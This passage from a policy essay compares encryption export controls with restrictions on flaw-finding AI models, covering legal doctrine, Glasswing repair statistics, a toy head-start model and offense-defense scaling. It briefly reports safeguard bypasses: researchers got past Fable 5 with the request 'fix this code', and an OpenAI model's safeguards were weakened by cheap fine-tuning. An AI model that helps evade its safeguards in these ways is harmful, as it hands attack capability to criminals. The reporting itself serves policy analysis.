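A recent ruling on computer files for printing guns supports Rozenshtein. New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents, and Defense Distributed, a company that publishes them, sued. A lower court dismissed the case, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in February 2026. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) holds that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone claiming protection must show that the code, as people actually use it, expresses ideas, and the company had not provided enough facts about its files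 to show this. The judges compared purely functional code to navigation charts for pilots, which courts have treated as products like a compass. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech.

The case did not involve AI, but a company that publishes model weights would find that test hard to meet. It might do better in the Sixth Circuit, which decided Peter Junger's case, though the government could still win there with a strong enough security reason. Research is better protected than weights. Rozenshtein contrasts weights with the academic work and readable code behind them, so a legally binding version of the NSA's pause on code-breaking research would face a stronger challenge than a requirement to get a licence before publishing weights.

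The June order raised a different difficulty, because Anthropic was not publishing weights. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner. According to Harvard Law Review, answering a foreigner's questions probably doesn't release the model. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract the technology from the answers. But skilled people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still don't count giving that program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more favorable to the government and calls its legal authority plausible. Export law therefore fits weights best, which nobody can recall once they are public, and fits poorly with remote access, which a company can cut off in an afternoon.

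### What central holding costs

A restriction that works still has costs, and the encryption cases are better evidence for some of them than for others.

The intrusions at Vodafone Greece and the American telephone carriers are direct evidence that intruders seek out access built for officials, and at Juniper someone took over a weakness that may have been deliberate. That restricted AI carries a similar danger is an inference. A thief with an escrow database could read the messages of everyone who relied on it, while a thief with Mythos 5 would have a very good tool for finding flaws but would still have to find and use them. A closer parallel to the escrow database is a list of flaws that a restricted model has found and nobody has yet repaired. If a few organizations hold such lists for much of the world's software, one break-in could give a thief ready-made ways into thousands of systems.

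Governments have made rules in private for both encryption and AI, and the cases are well documented. The State Department could change its 40-bit conditions without public comment, and Britain tried to keep secret even the existence of its notice to Apple. The Commerce Department sent its June letter to Anthropic privately, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it four days later. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over leading models but no coherent framework for deciding when to use it. Officials may have good reasons to hide evidence about a particular flaw, but those reasons don't justify hiding the standard a company has to meet.

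Whoever controls access also decides who is protected. Under the export rules, a foreign bank could use strong encryption for its transfers while its customers browsed with weak 40-bit keys. In June 2026 the Commerce Department decided, through its list, which organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first. If the government doesn't decide who gets access, the company does, and a small hospital may have no more influence over Anthropic than over the government.

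It is less certain that officials have used this power to punish anyone. EFF considers the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk retaliatory, and a court has temporarily blocked the designation. But that ruling did not concern the export order, so retaliation through export controls remains a suspicion. In a milder example from the encryption cases, officials gave better export terms to companies that promised key recovery.

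Of the harms from restricting access, harm to allies has the strongest support. Businesses and governments in friendly countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning and, Woodward and Rogoyski write, had no contractual remedy. In the 1990s, foreigners responded to American controls by making their own encryption, and several governments refused to join the key-escrow plan. Allies can't respond as easily this time, because few countries can afford to train a leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep open-weight models in reserve.

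The best of those open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of Amazon Ergo, so an American restriction could leave a European ministry choosing between an American model and a stronger Chinese one. This is still a prediction, because the June shutdown lasted only 18 days. Woodward and Rogoyski also think the danger to allies is mostly in the future, because intruders still get in mainly through basic security failings, which defenders can fix without a leading model.

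## Does wide access to defensive AI help defenders more than attackers?

Strong encryption protects the person who uses it and gives that person almost no power over anyone else. A bank that adopts AES can hide its own transfers but can't read another bank's. Ransomware gangs use encryption against their victims, but they have to break in by other means first. A model that finds software flaws is different, because most of the knowledge needed to repair a flaw is also needed to exploit it.

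In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic reported that the model also wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The flaw now has a patch, but a criminal who had run the same search first would have had the exploit before the maintainers knew about the flaw.

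The wording of a request does little to show whether it is meant for defense or attack. According to Luta Security, Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with the request "fix this code".

Users of encryption can outpace attackers by choosing a longer key, but people who repair software have no comparable advantage. They do usually have the source code, can search it before release and can protect millions of users with one update. An attacker, though, needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them and check that each repair breaks nothing else. Which side benefits more from wide access to defensive AI depends largely on which acts first.

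### What a head start is worth

In a toy example with invented numbers, defenders get a new model 90 days before attackers get anything as good. They immediately search their software and find 60 percent of its flaws. Repair takes longer because somebody has to write each patch and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

Suppose also that organizations patch half of the remaining systems every 30 days. They have patched half of them after 30 days, three-quarters after 60 and 87.5 percent after 90, when the attackers arrive. Defenders found only 60 percent of the flaws, so they have closed 87.5 percent of 60 percent, or 52.5 percent, of the total exposure, counting each flaw on each system as one unit. If organizations take 180 days to patch half of the remaining systems, they close only about 18 percent by then.

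In general, the share closed is *f* × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)), where *f* is the share of flaws that defenders find, *T* is the head start and *h* is the time they take to patch half of the remaining systems.

| Head start | Exposure closed if *h* is 30 days | Exposure closed if *h* is 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30% | 6.5% |
| 90 days | 52.5% | 18% |
| 180 days | 59% | 30% |
| 360 days | 60% | 45% |

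Defenders who patch quickly gain as much from a 30-day head start as slow ones gain from 180 days. After about 90 days, extra time does little for the quick ones because they can only fix the flaws they have found. Slow defenders could gain more from faster patching than from a better model. With a 90-day head start, patching twice as fast would remove 30 percent of their exposure, while finding 90 percent of the flaws but patching at their old pace would remove 26 percent.

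The example treats all flaws as equal, although closing half of them does not prevent half of the break-ins when one serious flaw is enough. It also assumes that attackers have no model until day 90, although some may have stolen one or built their own. It leaves out the risks of patching, too. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old version of a program with the patched one, so people who install updates late may be in more danger after the patch comes out than before. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks.

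The example is too gloomy because it leaves out that developers can use the same models to search new code before they release it. Flaws they remove before release never need a patch. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer in the long run, and thinks the danger lies in the period before then, when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

Defenders' head start on individual flaws is already shrinking. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, with more time for equipment that is hard to update. Anthropic says it shortened the wait because when one model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too.

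If attackers would have found the flaw within 90 days anyway, the longer deadline offered less protection than it seemed to. A shorter deadline may also make maintainers work faster. But in the toy example, defenders who lose two-thirds of their head start have to patch three times as fast to close the same exposure, and a shorter deadline doesn't increase the hours volunteers have available.

### What Glasswing found and repaired

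Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Mythos, is the closest thing to a real test of giving defenders a head start. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found by partners from April to July, plus 5,500 that Anthropic found in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of them were serious. The partner count comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The public figures on repairs cover much less than these counts of discoveries.

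| Software | Flaws found or reported | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150, by its maker, Mozilla | 271 | 271 |
| Companies' own code, in the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security tool | Not published | More than 2,100 |
| Open-source projects, serious flaws, by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Open-source projects, all flaws, by 30 November | 5,087 | 629 |

The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), and the other rows come from Anthropic's May update. That article's headline refers to Anthropic's repairs to its own systems.

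Organizations that search their own code seem to repair it much faster than open-source projects that receive reports from outside. Anthropic's explanation is that companies can patch their own code directly, while most open-source repairs depend on volunteers. This is a point in favour of wide access. The companies using Claude Security did not need Mythos, because the tool ran on the generally available Claude Opus 4.7. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that British government teams found 407 weaknesses, some of them critical, when they tried frontier models on public services.

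The open-source figures are less discouraging than they look, because many of the reports were recent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only 2,096 flaws that had been reported to maintainers and were still unrepaired in September. But Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, and people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly. None of these figures measures how many users installed the patches, as the repair rate in the toy example does.

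Critics doubt that the discoveries are as important as Anthropic suggests. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, makes the most detailed case. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Garrity found that Anthropic's public records on 2 November listed 37,966 possible flaws, of which only 217 were marked as fixed.

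That comparison is too harsh, because most of the 37,966 candidates were still waiting for a person to check them, and nobody can repair a flaw they haven't heard about. Of the 6,376 that outside reviewers had checked, 6,009 were real, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The count of repairs was probably also too low, since Garrity himself noticed in September that one of Anthropic's pages listed 421 patched flaws while another listed 202. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products do not appear in Anthropic's public list.

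Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, which sends findings without human review. A false or trivial report still takes a maintainer's time, so giving more people a flaw-finding model could slow the repair of serious flaws if they all send their results to the same few volunteers.

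Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly numbered flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also have exploited few of them if the flaws were dangerous and defenders repaired them in time.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, twice described in November how AI was affecting attacks and repairs. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

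Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two accounts are compatible because, as the agency is quoted as saying in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses were new. The agency also said that the tools gave attackers no ability they previously lacked. The tools did let them work faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. An AI agent may take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that people might not have noticed for years.

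The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, including installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping logs of what an intruder did. The attacks were also easy to detect because they were noisy, although future tools may be quieter. For most organizations, then, neglected basic security was a bigger problem in 2026 than lack of access to the best model. This may change. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models was altering the risk for every organization.

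The autumn attacks also show that defensive tools can be used in attacks. The attackers combined software designed for authorized security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Making those testing tools freely available helped criminals as well as defenders checking their own networks.

### The case for spreading defensive tools

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. His examples extend well beyond computing and include cleaner indoor air to prevent epidemics. His argument is partly political, because he thinks people who can protect themselves depend less on a central authority, and an authority strong enough to protect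 everyone could itself become dangerous.

The crypto wars support the political part of Buterin's argument, since governments did use their control over encryption to preserve their own access. But his proposal favours only technologies that help defence more than attack, and people disagree about whether a flaw-finding model does. Someone could accept his whole argument and still want to keep the newest version of Mythos from the public for a while.

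Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, makes a more practical case for open-weight models. He argues that a frontier subscription costing $200 a month cannot protect billions of devices, while local models could cheaply detect fraudulent emails, review logs and sort warnings on individual computers. He notes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, released the flaw-finding and repair systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. His argument is strongest for the routine jobs, because they don't need the best model and a program that recognizes fraudulent emails helps criminals much less than one that writes exploits.

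### Early access for defenders

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, recommends "differential access". Developers would promote wide use of low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default, while giving defenders priority at every level. The report argues that attackers often adopt a new tool faster than hospitals or power companies, which have to buy it, test it and train their staff, so attackers may start using it first even if everyone gets access on the same day.

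Glasswing roughly follows this plan. Anthropic later gave vetted users more access, which suggests that a company can partly separate defensive work from attacks. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 in which the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users approved for defensive work, and none for approved teams that carry out test attacks.

This works only while the company runs the model. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of an OpenAI model by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could at least monitor or block such retraining. Once people can download a model, nobody can stop them from retraining it.

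Early access helps only those who can act on it. In the toy example, an organization that patches slowly still has 82 percent of its exposure after 90 days. Without money for maintainers and help for small organizations, differential access will mostly protect those that were already well defended. Anthropic has started to offer some of this support, including free scans and subscriptions for open-source developers.

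Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, focuses more on what society does during the delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of building AI with a given ability falls so quickly that trying to limit it to a few groups permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls. But the first developers usually have the ability for some time before it becomes widely available. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare.

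Her argument points to a difference from the 1990s. Export controls kept strong encryption from the people who needed it, so most web users gained nothing from the wait. Delaying the release of a flaw-finding model can help everyone if the people who already have it repair shared software. But the delay has to end, and those who want to extend it should be able to show that repairs are continuing. Otherwise it becomes a long restriction that leaves the same flaws in place.

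### When more investment favours defenders

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more in finding flaws, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later, so optimists and pessimists could both be right at different times. While both sides find only a few of a program's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can still exploit most of the flaws they find. Once both sides find nearly all the flaws, defenders have already repaired most of the ones attackers discover.

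Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. The table shows how many flaws attackers have found and can still use.

| Share each side finds | Usable if defenders repair everything they find | Usable if defenders repair 30% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 97 |
| 50% | 250 | 425 |
| 90% | 90 | 657 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers have the most flaws to exploit when models can find half of them, and further improvement in the models favours defence. If defenders repair only 30 percent, better models keep helping attackers. Under these assumptions, the turning point exists only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find before attackers use them. After a 90-day head start, the quick repairers in the earlier example exceed that threshold, with 87.5 percent of their systems patched,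 but the slow ones have patched only 29 percent.

Finding software flaws has become easier. Anthropic reports that AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. The test is easier than searching all the world's software, so it doesn't show that defenders have reached the stage that favours them. Different models also tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders who patch quickly and hurts those who don't.

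According to Martin, David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term because AI systems that defend networks by themselves are not yet reliable enough. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little if its AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its own agent shuts down the wrong machine. This is a good reason to expect attackers to have an early advantage, though it doesn't show how long that advantage will last.

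### AI defences that work more like encryption

Some uses of AI, such as fraud detection, avoid much of this problem because they protect one person without giving anyone a new way to attack another. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made deceptive phone calls. But criminals with the same model may be able to practise against it until their messages get through, so a detector is less dependable than a good cipher.

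Machine-checked software is more like encryption. Programmers write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do, for example that it must never read another program's memory. They then write a mathematical proof that the program obeys the specification for every possible input, and a small checking program verifies each step. If the proof is right, even an attacker with a far better AI model can't find an input that violates the specification. Users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, so an AI model that nobody fully trusts can write it.

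The main obstacle to proving software correct has been labour. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a correctness proof for the core of an operating system, which took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C code. AI could greatly reduce that labour. Models can also help programmers rewrite old code in languages that automatically prevent many common memory errors, which gives weaker guarantees than a full proof but takes less effort.

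A proof that software is correct covers only the properties in its specification, and programmers can leave out an important one. The hardware may also not behave as the proof assumes. Large amounts of old software will probably never be proved correct. Attackers would also turn to the unproved parts of a system and to its users, as they did when encryption made network traffic harder to read.

Within those limits, the case for spreading encryption applies almost directly to these tools, because a criminal who uses them only makes his own software harder to break into. Spreading them would also create a familiar problem for governments, because police and intelligence agencies now rely on software flaws to get into encrypted phones and would lose many of those flaws.
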